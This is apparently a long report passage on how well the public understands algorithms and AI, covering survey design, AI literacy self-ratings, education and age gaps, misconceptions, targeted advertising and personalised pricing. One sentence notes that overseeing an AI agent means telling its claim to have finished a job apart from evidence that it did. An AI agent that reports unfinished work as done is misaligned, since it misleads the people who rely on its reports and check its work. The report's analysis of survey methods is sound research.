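| The user can schedule an email to send later | 13% |
| The service marks an email as read once the user opens it | 5% |
| The service sorts emails by time and date | 4% |
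| Not sure | 27% |

Some of the 51% must have guessed. Suppose that a share k knew the answer and everyone else picked blindly among the four options. The share of correct answers would then be k + (1 − k)/4. Setting this equal to 0.51 gives

k = (0.51 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.35

so only about 35% would have known. This subtracts too much, because it treats everyone who didn't know as a guesser, while 27% of respondents openly said that they were not sure and so had no chance of a lucky point. The 35% is therefore a lower bound. Working from the wrong answers gives a better estimate. Blind guessers choose wrongly three times in four, so the 22% who chose wrongly imply that about 29% of people guessed. About 7% would have guessed correctly, which leaves 44% who knew.

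People probably don't guess at random, though both corrections assume they do. Three times as many people chose scheduling as chose sorting by date, presumably because scheduling sounds cleverer. Even someone who has never wondered how a spam filter works can see that, of the four email features, it is the one that seems to require some judgement. If guessers ruled out two options and chose at random between the other two, the 22% of wrong answers would mean that 44% of people guessed, half of them correctly, and that only 29% knew the answer.

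Someone who thinks all four options in each question use AI would also do well on this quiz. Only one option does, and respondents may choose only one answer. This person can't say that all four use AI, so they pick the most impressive option and get the point.

The quiz had no hard questions. Kennedy and colleagues fitted an item response model and found that the average respondent had at least an even chance of answering each of the six items correctly, including the one about spam. They note that the scale gives less information about people with high awareness. The quiz shows only that the 30% with full marks recognised six common examples.

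The quiz was also about AI, a narrower category than algorithmic decisions. One wrong answer to the music question was shuffle play, in which software chooses the next song without human judgement. The 5% who picked it had identified an automated choice, even though they were wrong about AI.

### Comparing two answers from the same person

In late November and early December 2024, Gallup asked nearly 4,000 US adults whether they had used a product with AI in the past seven days. 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were unsure. Gallup then asked about six kinds of product: virtual assistants, navigation apps, weather apps, social media, streaming services and online shopping. 99% had used at least one in the past week, and 83% had used at least four. Maese concludes in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* that 64% of Americans use AI without realising it.

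The design is clever because people don't have to judge their own knowledge. They report what they did, and the researchers look for a contradiction. The questions are also about the respondent's own week, whereas Pew's quiz was about products in general.

The headline overstates the answers, though, because the 64% combines the 50% who said no with the 14% who were unsure. Saying "I'm not sure" isn't a denial, and for many products it is the most accurate answer someone outside the company can give.

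Whether those 50% were wrong depends on what counts as using AI. Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Suppose Ellen checked the forecast on Monday and on Friday streamed a film that a friend had recommended. Gallup would say she used two AI products. She could reply that she looked up the temperature and typed in a title, and that she didn't use whatever else the two companies run on their servers. She may not know that the streaming service also chose the rows of films she scrolled past, which would be a real gap in her knowledge, or she may know this and not call it AI.

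Many people seem to have something else in mind when they hear the term. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29% named chatbots, by far the most common answer. Robots and science fiction followed with 8%, images and videos with 7%, and generative AI or large language models with 6%. Search engines reached 3%, and neither weather apps nor streaming services nor social media feeds made the list of answers given by at least 3%. First associations are not definitions, and somebody who thinks of ChatGPT first may still agree that a feed uses AI when asked. But about half of adults in the same survey did not use chatbots at all, and many of them could sincerely say that they hadn't used AI that week. (Pew had not asked the question before, so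 it can't show what people had in mind when Gallup called on them fourteen months earlier.)

Virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa give the firmest evidence for Gallup's conclusion, because understanding a spoken request is clearly a task that normally takes human intelligence. Maese reports that 35% of those who had said no had used one in the past week, which is about 18% of all adults (35% of 50%). Adding the unsure who had used one (47% of 14%) brings the total to about 24%. So between a sixth and a quarter of Americans had talked to an AI product but did not say so when asked, and the 64% is better read as the most that Gallup's data could support.

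Questions about frequency have the same problem. In February 2026, 36% of adults told Pew that they interacted with AI at least several times a day, 30% said about once a day or several times a week, and 34% said less often. Anyone with an email account, a phone and a social media feed probably encounters AI more often than the last group reported, but their answers may be accurate if they were counting only conversations with a chatbot.

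### Predicting what an algorithm will do

Behavioural tasks avoid the vocabulary. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people in the United States each saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, ranked by one of 25 algorithms. The feed included some of the lowest-ranked posts at the bottom and came with no explanation. Participants then practised on pairs of new posts, choosing the one they thought would rank higher and learning each time whether they were right, before doing the same task without feedback. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer above the 50% expected from blind guessing.

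The researchers predicted that people would succeed only if an algorithm's criterion came readily to mind, the criterion was a single idea, and people applied it the same way the software did. Participants chose correctly 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the other twenty. The highest accuracy for any of those twenty was 61.6%.

The complexity of the software made little difference to how well people predicted a feed. They could predict a feed that a large language model had ranked by writing quality, because they have their own sense of good writing. They did much worse when a simple program ranked posts by the proportion of commas in their punctuation, since hardly anyone thinks to look at commas.

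The researchers also asked people to describe how they thought the ranking worked, which turned out to be a different skill from predicting its results. Only 133 of the 1,250 gave an account that matched the algorithm completely or closely. Yet 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of the pairs correctly even though their explanation matched poorly or not at all. One feed ranked posts by likes alone, but many participants believed that retweets, replies or views also mattered. Their predictions were usually right because posts with many likes tend to have many of those too. These people would pass a test of awareness based on predictions but fail one based on explanations. Like some folk theories of the Facebook feed, their wrong explanation was good enough for the task, but paying a service to boost retweets would not have raised a post's rank in this feed.

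The task has clear limits as a measure of awareness. Participants knew from the start that an algorithm had ranked the posts, so the task can't show whether people notice one unprompted. Unlike users of real feeds, they also got feedback and saw low-ranked posts. The 85% measures how well people can learn a predictable rule under favourable conditions. To find out what people already know about their own feeds, researchers would have to run the same task on those feeds, with no training round and with the platform's actual ranking as the answer key.

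### Do self-ratings track tested knowledge?

Two papers from 2026 suggest that people who rate their own AI literacy highly often don't do well on tests of it. AI literacy is a broader subject than awareness of algorithms, but if the same is true of awareness, a single self-rating question in a survey may not be enough to measure it.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, had 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers rate their own AI abilities and take a test. One self-rating item was "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." One test question asked which of four tasks calls for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new costumes for video game characters. The twelve correlations between four self-rated abilities and three tested ones ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no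 relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

A statistical grouping of the teachers found 43 with high self-ratings and weaker test results, and 59 who rated themselves low but scored near the average. Because the errors went in both directions, researchers can't correct self-ratings by lowering them all.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three other studies that compared people's overall self-rating with their overall test score. The correlations were 0.21, 0.04 and 0.05, and the pooled estimate was 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156). Taken at face value, self-ratings would account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores (0.055 squared). Poor tests alone don't explain the low figure, because one of the tests correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test but at only 0.04 with self-ratings.

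Verí acknowledges in the preprint that three studies provide limited evidence. All three came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. The largest supplied 77% of the weight, and its published correlation and p-value are inconsistent with each other. Without it, the interval becomes too wide to be useful. The pooled figure is a good reason not to substitute self-ratings for tests, but it doesn't establish that self-ratings and test scores are unrelated in the population.

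Some other self-reports do track knowledge. In the German study, people who said they had often thought about how algorithms influence their internet use also tended to do better on the awareness test, with a correlation of 0.41. In Pew's quiz, those who said they had heard a lot about AI averaged 4.7 correct answers out of six, against 1.4 for those who had heard nothing. A plausible explanation is that people can remember what they have done or heard, but poorly informed people don't know enough about AI to judge how well they understand it. However, none of these studies was designed to test this.

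### Which instrument suits which kind of awareness

A quiz is the best way to measure awareness of existence if it includes things without algorithms, lets people say that they don't know, and asks about each product separately so that Tom's answers can reveal what he doesn't know. It should also describe what the software does and avoid the words "AI" and "algorithm" in as many questions as possible. When a direct question would give away the answer, as with filtered feeds, an indirect question like the one about Sarah's post works better.

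Measuring awareness of how algorithms operate requires prediction tasks or knowledge items like the German ones. The AMCA scale's items on human-algorithm interplay cover the same topic, but they record what people claim to know. These claims are also worth measuring, because a user who is sure she understands her feed has little reason to look up how it works.

Awareness that an algorithm was applied in one's own case is harder to measure because the right answer differs from person to person. Researchers need a record of what the software did in each case. FeedVis supplied one for Facebook posts. A lender could similarly ask applicants whether a person or a program had decided their case and check the answers against its files. Among the surveys, Gallup's comparison comes closest to this kind of check, but Gallup had to infer that respondents had used AI from their use of a weather app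 or a shopping site.

Almost no instrument measures whether people know how much algorithms decide for them. Pew asks people how often they interact with AI but has no true figure to compare their answers with. One result from its 2022 survey suggests that people who recognize uses of AI may still not know how much it does. Among those who correctly identified all six uses of AI, including spam filters, 25% thought they interacted with AI less often than several times a week. A proper measure would ask people to estimate how many choices software made for them on a given day, then compare their estimates with an actual count.

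AI agents that log their actions could make that count easier. But Verí reviewed 24 studies, most of them reports on tests and questionnaires, and found no validated test for individuals that covered everything a person needs to supervise an agent, such as limiting its permissions and distinguishing its claim to have finished a job from evidence that it did.

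## Differences in awareness by education, age and income

In January 2022, 76% of Germans with higher education knew that software chooses the news people see online, compared with 45% of those with the least schooling. Researchers have found gaps in the same direction in Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United States, though most are smaller.

*Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps* (Cotter and Reisdorf, 2020) connects such differences to the knowledge gap hypothesis, which Tichenor, Donohue and Olien put forward in 1970. The hypothesis holds that better-off people pick up information from the mass media faster than others do, so news coverage of a subject can widen differences in what people know about it. People can also learn about algorithms by using them, but better-off people tend to use the internet more, and with more freedom to explore. Cotter and Reisdorf surveyed a random sample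 of US internet users about what influences search results, such as a user's location and past searches, and found that knowledge was related to socioeconomic background.

### How large the gaps are

*Kjennskap til algoritmer* (Gran, Booth and Bucher, 2021) reports a survey from autumn 2018 in which 1,624 Norwegians rated their own awareness of algorithms. *Awareness of Algorithmic Selection and Attitudes in Switzerland* (Latzer, Festic and Kappeler, 2020) reports a survey begun a few weeks later, in which 1,202 Swiss internet users marked ten statements as correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. The German figures come from *Artificial intelligence and the dawn of an algorithmic divide*, in which Eder and Sjøvaag reanalysed interviews with 1,090 people. In the Gallup survey that Maese describes, Americans said whether they had used AI in the past week.

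| Survey | Share who | Least / most educated | Oldest / youngest | Women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2018 | rated their awareness above "none" | 54% / 76% | 40% / 73% | 52% / 67% |
| Switzerland, 2018–19 | got at least 8 of 10 statements right | 31% / 50% | 22% / about 46% | 30% / 48% |
| Germany, 2022 | knew that software selects online news | 45% / 76% | 37% / 75% (ages 18–24) | 59% / 67% |
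| United States, 2024 | said they had used AI that week | 31% / 47% | 23% / 46% | not given |

(Eder and Sjøvaag report how much of the informed and the uninformed each group made up. The German rates in the table are a recalculation from those shares. The youngest German respondents were under 18, and about 45% of them knew, but there were only about 26 of them, so the table gives the 18–24s instead.)

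The American row is the hardest to interpret because graduates may be better at recognising AI in products that everyone uses, or may use chatbots more, and Gallup's question doesn't distinguish between the two. In Gallup's breakdown by income, 45% of people in households earning at least $120,000 a year said they had used AI, compared with 38% in the middle band and 30% of those below $60,000. The gap by location was similar, with 44% in large cities and 31% in rural areas.

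Awareness does not fall steadily with age. Norwegians aged 30 to 49 were as likely as those under 30 to report some awareness. In Germany, between 67% and 75% of every age group from 18 to 64 knew about news selection, but only 54% of those aged 65 to 74 and 37% of those over 75 did. The age gap in these surveys is mostly between older people and everyone else. (Eder and Sjøvaag name the 55–64s as the most knowledgeable, but that group made up the largest share of the informed only because it was the largest group in the sample.)

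Even the better-informed groups had gaps in their knowledge. In Switzerland, 90% of users knew that internet services can tailor recommendations to a person's interests. Yet only 19% knew that Facebook does not employ people to put together each user's feed, while 38% thought it did and 43% were unsure. Many people evidently knew that content was being chosen for them but did not know that software was choosing it.

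The Norwegian, Swiss and German surveys all took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so their percentages can't be taken as current levels. The pattern was still present in 2025, when the oldest respondents in the Nebraska poll were far less aware than the youngest. A Czech study published the same year scored 1,213 people from 0 to 1 on their understanding of personalised content. Reporterzy.info's *Algorithmic personalization study. Who and how understands digital media* (2025) reports scores of about 0.81 to 0.82 for two groups with higher education, women aged 15 to 24 and men aged 35 to 44, against about 0.67 for people with vocational schooling. The researchers, Moravec and colleagues, based the score partly on how much control people felt they had over what they saw, so wrongly feeling in control would raise a person's score.

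Nearly all of these figures come from Europe and the United States. Eder and Sjøvaag also cite a 2024 study by Ross Arguedas covering 28 countries, in which younger people, men and the better educated were on average more likely to have heard of AI.

### Whether the gaps are closing

Gran and colleagues asked the same question in 2016 and 2018, and the share of Norwegians who reported no awareness at all fell from 58% to 41%. They could not explain such a large drop from their own data, but they suspect that the EU's new privacy law and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, both in the news in the first half of 2018, contributed to it.

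Among Norwegians without higher education, the share with no awareness of algorithms had fallen from 64% to 46% by 2018. Among those with the longest university education, it had fallen from 36% to 24%. The gap therefore shrank from 28 percentage points to 22, which Gran and colleagues welcome as a smaller digital divide. But the relative gap grew slightly, with the least educated going from 1.8 to 1.9 times as likely as the most educated to have no awareness.

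The gap between people over 50 and those under 30 also narrowed in points, from 41 to 33. The gap between women and men widened from 10 to 14.

### The Dutch study of misconceptions

For *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context* (2021), Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese asked 2,106 Dutch adults in the summer of 2019 whether each of five statements about algorithms in the media was true or false. The researchers considered all five false. The table shows how many people marked each one true.

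| Statement | All | Low education | High education | Correct answers, low ÷ high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms are completely independent of human influence | 54% | 63% | 44% | 0.67 |
| They are always neutral and free of bias | 53% | 68% | 31% | 0.47 |
| They can solve every problem in society | 44% | 59% | 21% | 0.52 |
| They match humans in critical reasoning and intelligence | 54% | 65% | 39% | 0.57 |
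| They will replace human workers in the media | 64% | 71% | 53% | 0.63 |

Women made more errors than men on every statement, by 7 to 17 points. People aged 55 and over made more errors than those under 35 on the first four statements, by 9 to 20 points, but the age groups did not differ significantly on the last one.

Since all five statements were false, anyone who tends to agree with survey statements would appear to hold all five misconceptions. Some respondents probably did answer this way. Of those who got all five wrong, 74% said they had no source of information about algorithms, compared with 20% of those who made no errors. People guessing at random would get all five wrong only about 3% of the time (½ to the fifth power), so respondents who had never heard anything about the subject and answered "true" five times seem more likely to have been agreeing out of habit than stating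 beliefs.

Could this habit account for the whole difference between education groups? Suppose that a share *a* of a group answers "true" every time and that everyone else in the group gets a given statement wrong with probability *q*. The share who answer it correctly is then

(1 − a)(1 − q)

If the two education groups differed only in their habit of agreeing, *q* would be the same for both. Dividing one group's share of correct answers by the other's would then cancel *q* and give the same number for all five statements. Instead, the numbers in the last column of the table range from 0.67 down to 0.47. Even if this habit explained the entire gap on the first statement, 46% of less educated respondents should have recognised the claim about bias as false, but only 32% did. The habit may therefore account for a good part of the gap, but less educated respondents also seem to have been more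 likely to believe that algorithms are neutral.

The Swiss survey supports this conclusion, because agreeing with its statements tended to raise scores rather than lower them. Seven of the ten statements were true, so a person who marked them all as correct would have scored seven, slightly above the average of 6.5. If less educated people agree more readily, that should have raised their scores, yet they still did worse than more educated people.

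The answers to two of the Dutch statements are also less certain now than they were in 2019. It was easier then to say that algorithms do not match human reasoning, and people who follow the field closely disagree about it. The claim about media workers is a forecast, and Zarouali and colleagues accept that it might come true one day. It produced the most errors and the smallest education gap, as one might expect when nobody knew the answer. Without these two statements, the average gap between the least and most educated rises from 27 points to 31.

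The statement about independence has a different weakness, because the Dutch survey counts it as a misconception to think that algorithms work without human influence. On the AMCA scale, which Zarouali helped to develop, people show awareness by accepting that algorithms need no human judgement to choose what a user sees. Someone who had learned this might reasonably think that algorithms work without human influence too.

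### What might explain the gaps

In the German interviews, half the respondents answered questions about "algorithms" and the other half about "artificial intelligence". Among the least educated, 46% did not know the term "algorithm" and 26% did not know "artificial intelligence", compared with 3% and 4% among the most educated. The education gap was therefore about twice as large with "algorithm". A survey that depends on that word will make less educated people look more ignorant of the software than they are, and Gran and colleagues acknowledge that their own question carries this risk.

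A comparison between countries also suggests that vocabulary is a poor guide to what people know. In autumn 2019, Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, in *Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online*, surveyed about 1,000 people aged 18 to 65 in each of Germany, Great Britain and the United States. The term "artificial intelligence" was familiar to 86% of Germans, 74% of Britons and 67% of Americans. Yet almost exactly the same share in each country, 43% or 44%, knew that such technology arranges social media feeds. (They publish these results by country, without a breakdown by education or age.)

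Unfamiliar vocabulary can't fully explain the differences by education, however. None of the ten Swiss statements contains the word "algorithm", yet the most educated were 19 percentage points more likely than the least educated to get at least eight right.

Confident people may claim more awareness than equally knowledgeable people who are less confident. Researchers raise this possibility mainly when comparing men and women. In Switzerland, 84% of men and 64% of women said they understood the term "algorithm", a gap of 20 points. The gap was almost as large on a factual quiz, where the shares of men and women with high scores differed by 18 points, which suggests that women's modesty alone does not explain it. Confidence could still have affected the quiz results if men guessed where women ticked "unsure", because a guess could earn a point and "unsure" could not. But in the Dutch survey,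 everyone had to choose between true and false, and women still made more errors. However, Eder and Sjøvaag note that Cotter and Reisdorf found no effect of gender on what Americans knew about search engines.

There is little sign that better educated people know more about algorithms because they were taught about them. In Switzerland, 42% of the most educated and 35% of the least educated had come across the subject at school, university or work. Among Dutch respondents with otherwise similar characteristics, those who named school as a source made no fewer errors than others. The Dutch sample had an average age of 54, so most respondents had left school long before Facebook existed.

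News coverage fits the knowledge gap hypothesis better. Among Swiss users, 60% of the most educated had read or heard about algorithms in newspapers or on television, compared with 43% of the least educated. But news coverage can't explain the age gap. Users over 65 were the most likely to have heard about algorithms from the news (67%, compared with 45% of those under 26), yet they had the lowest scores.

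Older people may know less about algorithmic decisions because they spend less time on the services that use them, and so have fewer chances to notice. In Illinois, the Facebook users who knew about the filter were those who visited most often and changed their settings. In Switzerland, 60% of users aged 36 to 45 sometimes felt that search results had been sorted specifically for them, compared with 40% of those over 65.

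### Do the gaps survive controls for use?

The Norwegian, Swiss and German figures only compare groups, so they can't show whether a graduate knows more than a less educated person who uses the same services for as many hours. Education and age also overlap, because older Europeans had fewer chances to study.

Zarouali and colleagues come closer to an answer with a regression that includes age, gender, education and sources of information. All else being equal, highly educated respondents held 0.66 fewer misconceptions than the least educated, and women held 0.37 more than men. Adding up the error rates in the table gives a raw difference between the same education groups of about 1.4 misconceptions, so roughly half of it remains. (This comparison is approximate. The published error rates add up to 2.7 errors per person, but the paper gives an average of 2.3.)

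In the regression, people who named their own experience as a source of information held 0.44 fewer misconceptions. But people can learn from experience without using a service often, and Zarouali and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure familiarity with technology. The education gap therefore remains after controlling for age and where people get their information, but the Dutch data can't establish whether it would remain after controlling for use.

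A gap in awareness between education groups would still be real even if it disappeared after controlling for screen time. Suppose one sister leaves school at 16, takes a cleaning job and looks at her phone on breaks. The other graduates at 22, spends the day at a computer and notices that her colleagues' search results differ from hers. Comparing only women with equal screen time would remove this difference in knowledge from the statistics, but the cleaner would still know less than her sister. Controlling for screen time would help to identify the cause, and might suggest that practice with the services would do more good than a lecture.

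### Are the least aware the most exposed?

Nearly all the questions in these surveys concern feeds, adverts, search results and recommendations, where a mistake usually does little harm. The groups who know least about these might also face more decisions with serious consequences, such as credit refusals and benefit checks. This is plausible for people on low incomes, because they claim means-tested benefits more often than the rich and, judging by the Gallup figures, are less likely to recognise AI when they use it. But these are facts about the group as a whole, and they don't show that the particular people whom software assesses are the ones who don't know about it.

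Low awareness and high exposure to algorithmic decisions overlap less by age than by education or income. A 25-year-old who sends fifty job applications probably encounters far more screening software than her grandfather, who retired years ago and belongs to the least aware group of all. He may still be subject to automated decisions about insurance or medical care.

Some surveys have asked about more serious uses of algorithms. Eder and Sjøvaag cite a 2019 study of 10,960 Europeans by Grzymek and Puntschuh, in which about a fifth didn't know that algorithms are used in areas such as lending, job selection and medical diagnosis. This figure covers only awareness that such uses exist, so we can't tell from it how many of that fifth had been refused a loan or a job. The German interviews covered 17 areas of life, but Eder and Sjøvaag analysed only news selection. To test directly how many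 unaware people have been subject to such decisions, researchers would have to measure people's general awareness and then check the same people's applications against the files of lenders, employers or agencies.

In the Swiss survey, less educated and older users tended to feel less exposed online. Among the least educated users, 64% thought that other people faced greater dangers on the internet than they did, compared with 51% of the most educated. Among users over 65, 38% believed that companies like Google and Facebook had no interest in their data, about twice the share among those under 26.

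## Whether people recognise targeted advertising and personalised prices

Ellen, the nurse from the opening section, is helping to plan her sister's wedding when she sees a florist's advert on her phone for table flowers at $90. The florist might be offering the same flowers for $75 to her brother, who is sitting beside her, but she could only find out by looking at his phone.

FeedVis could show Facebook users what the filter had left out because the missing posts came from their own friends. With targeted adverts and personalised prices, people would instead need to see what strangers were shown.

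### How advertisers reach a particular person

Targeting usually begins with tracking. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin and Rainie, 2019) describes the Facebook pixel, code that companies put on their own websites to record what Facebook users do there and send that record to Facebook. If Ellen compares florists on such sites, Facebook can learn about it even if she has never mentioned the wedding in a post.

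Software then infers her interests from this record and from what she posts, likes and shares. It files her under categories, and advertisers choose which categories to reach. They can also ask to reach people who resemble their existing customers.

When Ellen opens a page, the advertisers whose criteria she fits compete for the space in an automatic auction. In a simplified version, the software ranks them by

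expected value = bid per click × estimated probability of a click

Suppose an airline bids $4 per click and the software estimates a 0.5% chance that Ellen will click, which makes the space worth 2 cents. A florist bids only $1.50, but the software puts her chance of clicking at 2%, so the florist wins with 3 cents. Even if the florist asked only for adults living nearby, Ellen may see its advert while her brother sees a different one, because the software estimates what each of them will click on.

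### What people know about targeting

McDonald and Cranor's 2010 paper, *Americans' Attitudes About Internet Behavioral Advertising Practices*, found that 86% of the internet users surveyed thought websites tailored adverts to the sites a person had visited. Only 39% thought that anyone based adverts on the content of emails, although Gmail had done so for years. Only 11% understood the advertising industry's explanation of how to opt out.

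The 86% figure may overstate awareness, because the survey described the practice to people before they answered. *Smart, Useful, Scary, Creepy* (2012) reports 48 interviews in which people could explain themselves more fully. Many knew that companies tailor adverts in some way but were surprised to learn that their browsing history was involved.

The Pew Research Center took a more direct approach in September 2018 and had 963 US Facebook users look themselves up. Facebook then had a page called "Your ad preferences", which listed the interests it had inferred for each user. Hitlin and Rainie report that 88% found categories there, and a third of all users found 21 or more. Seventy-four per cent said they had not known that the list existed, and 12% said they had. (Most of the others had no categories, so Pew did not ask them. Among users who did have categories, 84% had not known.)

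One of Pew's chart titles describes this as users not knowing that Facebook "classifies their interests", but Pew's question was narrower. A user could know that Facebook guesses at their interests without knowing that it lists the guesses on a settings page. In another Pew survey a few months earlier, 79% of social media users said that platforms could easily work out their hobbies and interests, and 71% said the same of their politics. The 74% is therefore a poor measure of how many people were unaware of targeting, though it does suggest that few had seen what Facebook had concluded about them.

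After seeing the list, 59% of users called it accurate and 27% called it inaccurate. About half had a political label. Most of them accepted it, but 36% of self-described moderates thought theirs was wrong, compared with 20% of liberals and 25% of conservatives. Hitlin and Rainie point out that a wrong label doesn't necessarily make the targeting fail, because advertisers want people who behave alike and may not care what those people call themselves.

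Advertisers have also tried to inform people with a small icon and a short phrase on the advert itself. The people interviewed for *Smart, Useful, Scary, Creepy* were unfamiliar with the icons. In an online experiment with 1,505 participants, half remembered the adverts they had seen, but only 12% correctly remembered the phrase attached to them. Most thought that clicking on the icon or phrase would make more adverts pop up.

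People also seem to imagine something milder than tracking when they hear that adverts are "tailored". Turow, King and Hoofnagle (2010) found that 55% of Americans aged 18 to 24 did not want tailored adverts. The share rose to 86% if the tailoring was based on tracking them across other websites, and to 90% if it was based on tracking what they did offline.

### The belief that phones listen

Some people who see a surprisingly relevant advert conclude that their phone has picked up their conversation. In a 2019 survey by Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, 43% of smartphone owners believed their phone recorded their conversations without permission.

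In a 2018 study, researchers at Northeastern University looked for eavesdropping in more than 17,000 Android apps. They found none that secretly switched on the microphone and sent the sound elsewhere, though some sent pictures or recordings of the screen to other companies. Their method would have missed an app that first turned speech into text on the phone, so they could not rule out eavesdropping altogether. Voice assistants sometimes start recording by mistake. In January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over such recordings by Siri, while denying wrongdoing.

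Even so, the advert can usually be explained without the microphone. Ellen and her sister talk about florists because a wedding is coming up, and for the same reason one of them has probably searched for florists, opened a florist's website or joined a group for brides. The wedding led to both the conversation and the advert, but Ellen remembers only the conversation.

Chance will supply more matches than most people expect. Suppose Ellen sees 100 adverts a day and mentions ten things that somebody sells, and that any given advert has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching any given thing she mentioned. The expected number of matches is

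100 × 10 × 1/2,000 = 0.5 a day

or three to four a week, with no targeting at all. People who test their phones by talking loudly about cat food rarely count the cat food adverts they were getting before.

People who believe their phones listen to their conversations have often noticed, more or less correctly, that a company chose an advert for them, but they are probably wrong about how it did so. This mistake matters in practice if someone turns off their microphone and feels safer, but leaves the actual tracking unchanged.

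### How a price becomes personal

Critics call personalised pricing "surveillance pricing". Owens (2026), president of the Washington think tank Groundwork Collaborative, defined it in Senate testimony as charging people different prices for the same item based on personal data.

The simplest method is to change the listed price, so that Ellen sees $90 and her brother sees $75. The florist could also list the flowers at $90 for everyone and send her brother a $15 voucher. Each would pay the same as before, but Ellen would be less likely to find out or feel cheated. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Price is Right* (2026) recommends that companies offer personalised discounts only from real "baseline" prices, since a seller could otherwise raise the listed price and then give most people a discount.

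A seller can also charge everyone the same prices but change which products each person sees first. According to Jacobs's *Online shoppers in New York are seeing a new warning*, the travel site Orbitz steered Mac users towards more expensive hotels than it did PC users in the early 2010s. A Mac user and a PC user who compared prices for the same hotel would have found no difference.

Airlines and hotels have long adjusted prices to demand, and shoppers easily confuse this with personalisation. Mondaq's *Your Data, Your Price* distinguishes prices that respond to the market from those that respond to the individual. Hedges (2026), who criticised surveillance pricing at the same Senate hearing as Owens, considers ordinary dynamic pricing useful. Sellers also run random price tests, which are neither dynamic nor personalised pricing.

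| What determines the price | Two shoppers at the same moment | Does it depend on who they are? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, stock or competitors' prices | See the same price | No |
| A random test | May see different prices | No |
| Personal data | May see different prices | Yes |

If a fare goes up between Ellen's first visit and her second, she may suspect that the airline has recognised her, but rising demand would produce the same increase. She can rule out rising demand by checking the fare on her phone and her brother's at the same moment. If the two fares differ, she still can't tell whether the airline is personalising prices or testing them at random. She would need to compare the prices shown to many shoppers whose characteristics she knew, because in a random test the chance of getting a given price doesn't depend on a person's income or browsing history.

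### How often it happens

Surveys of awareness of personalised prices mean little without some idea of how common the practice is, because people can only overlook personalised prices that sellers actually charge. The European Commission had testers visit 160 shopping sites in eight countries for a study it published in 2018. Prices for identical products differed between personalised and ordinary visits in only about 6% of cases, and the median difference was under 1.6%. Changing the order of products was far more common, with 61% of the sites doing it.

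In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight suppliers of pricing software, including Mastercard and McKinsey, to describe their products, and in January 2025 its staff published a first summary. The companies had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops, and their tools could use a person's location, browsing history or mouse movements. The staff gave hypothetical examples, such as a new parent who sees more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results. The findings show what the software can do, but not how many shoppers paid more because of it. Two of the five commissioners objected to publishing before the study was finished.

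In December 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork published the best evidence that shoppers see different prices for the same groceries. They asked 437 volunteers in four US cities to add the same items from the same shop to their baskets on Instacart, a grocery delivery service, at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and some had five. The largest gap on one item was 23%. At a Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost some volunteers $3.99 and others $4.79. The total cost of identical baskets varied by about 7%.

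Each volunteer had seen an ordinary-looking price for eggs and would have noticed nothing unusual without comparing it with the others' prices. Because the test compared prices at the same moment, it ruled out changes in demand as the cause of the differences, but it could not show that personal data determined who paid what. Instacart said that it had assigned the prices at random; if so, the volunteers had found a large pricing experiment, not personalised prices. The company stopped these tests later that month.

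Other well-known cases are also less clear on inspection. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* quotes the city council's claim that a former economist at a ride-hailing company revealed that its app raises fares when a phone's battery is low. The claim probably comes from a 2016 radio interview with Keith Chen, then head of economic research at Uber. Chen said that people with low batteries were more willing to accept higher fares, but that Uber did not use battery level to set fares.

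New York legislators write in the Bronx Times' *Governor Hochul* that the recruitment site ZipRecruiter increased its profits by 84% after using customer data to set prices. The customers were employers, and the economists Dubé and Misra, who ran the pricing experiment with the company, attribute most of the gain to correcting a price that had been too low. A better single price for everyone would have raised profit by 55%, and personalisation raised that profit by a further 19% (1.55 × 1.19 ≈ 1.84).

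Companies personalise discounts. Chad Yoes, a former pricing executive at Walmart whom Jacobs quotes, says that big retailers use personal data mainly for coupons and loyalty offers and do not systematically raise listed prices for individuals. Yoes has an interest in the matter because he consults for retailers, but his account is consistent with the little that outsiders have been able to measure. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that many people suspect grocers, airlines and ride-hailing firms of surveillance pricing, but that "public evidence is limited". In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

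### What people think sellers may do

Since shoppers can't report whether they have paid a personalised price, researchers have asked them about the rules instead. *Americans, Marketers, and the Internet*, by Turow, Bleakley and colleagues, brings together a series of national surveys that began in 1999. In the 2005 survey, 64% of adult internet users did not know that an online shop may legally charge different people different prices at the same time of day, and 71% did not know that an ordinary shop may do so.

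There is little evidence that people have learned the rule since then. In a national survey of 2,014 US adults in autumn 2022, fewer than a third knew that online shops may legally vary their prices by a customer's location. This question differs too much from the earlier one to measure a trend, because someone could accept the general rule but doubt that it covers location.

Both questions test knowledge of the law, which is easy to mistake for awareness of the practice. Ellen's brother might be convinced that every airline personalises its fares and that this is illegal. He would count as ignorant in these surveys despite being more suspicious than most people. Being wrong about the law matters more for someone like Ellen, who assumes it guarantees her the same price as everyone else and so never compares prices.

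Companies that explain how they use data tend to do so in a privacy policy. *Persistent Misperceptions* (2018) cites an estimate by McDonald and Cranor that reading every policy a person comes across would take 25 days a year.

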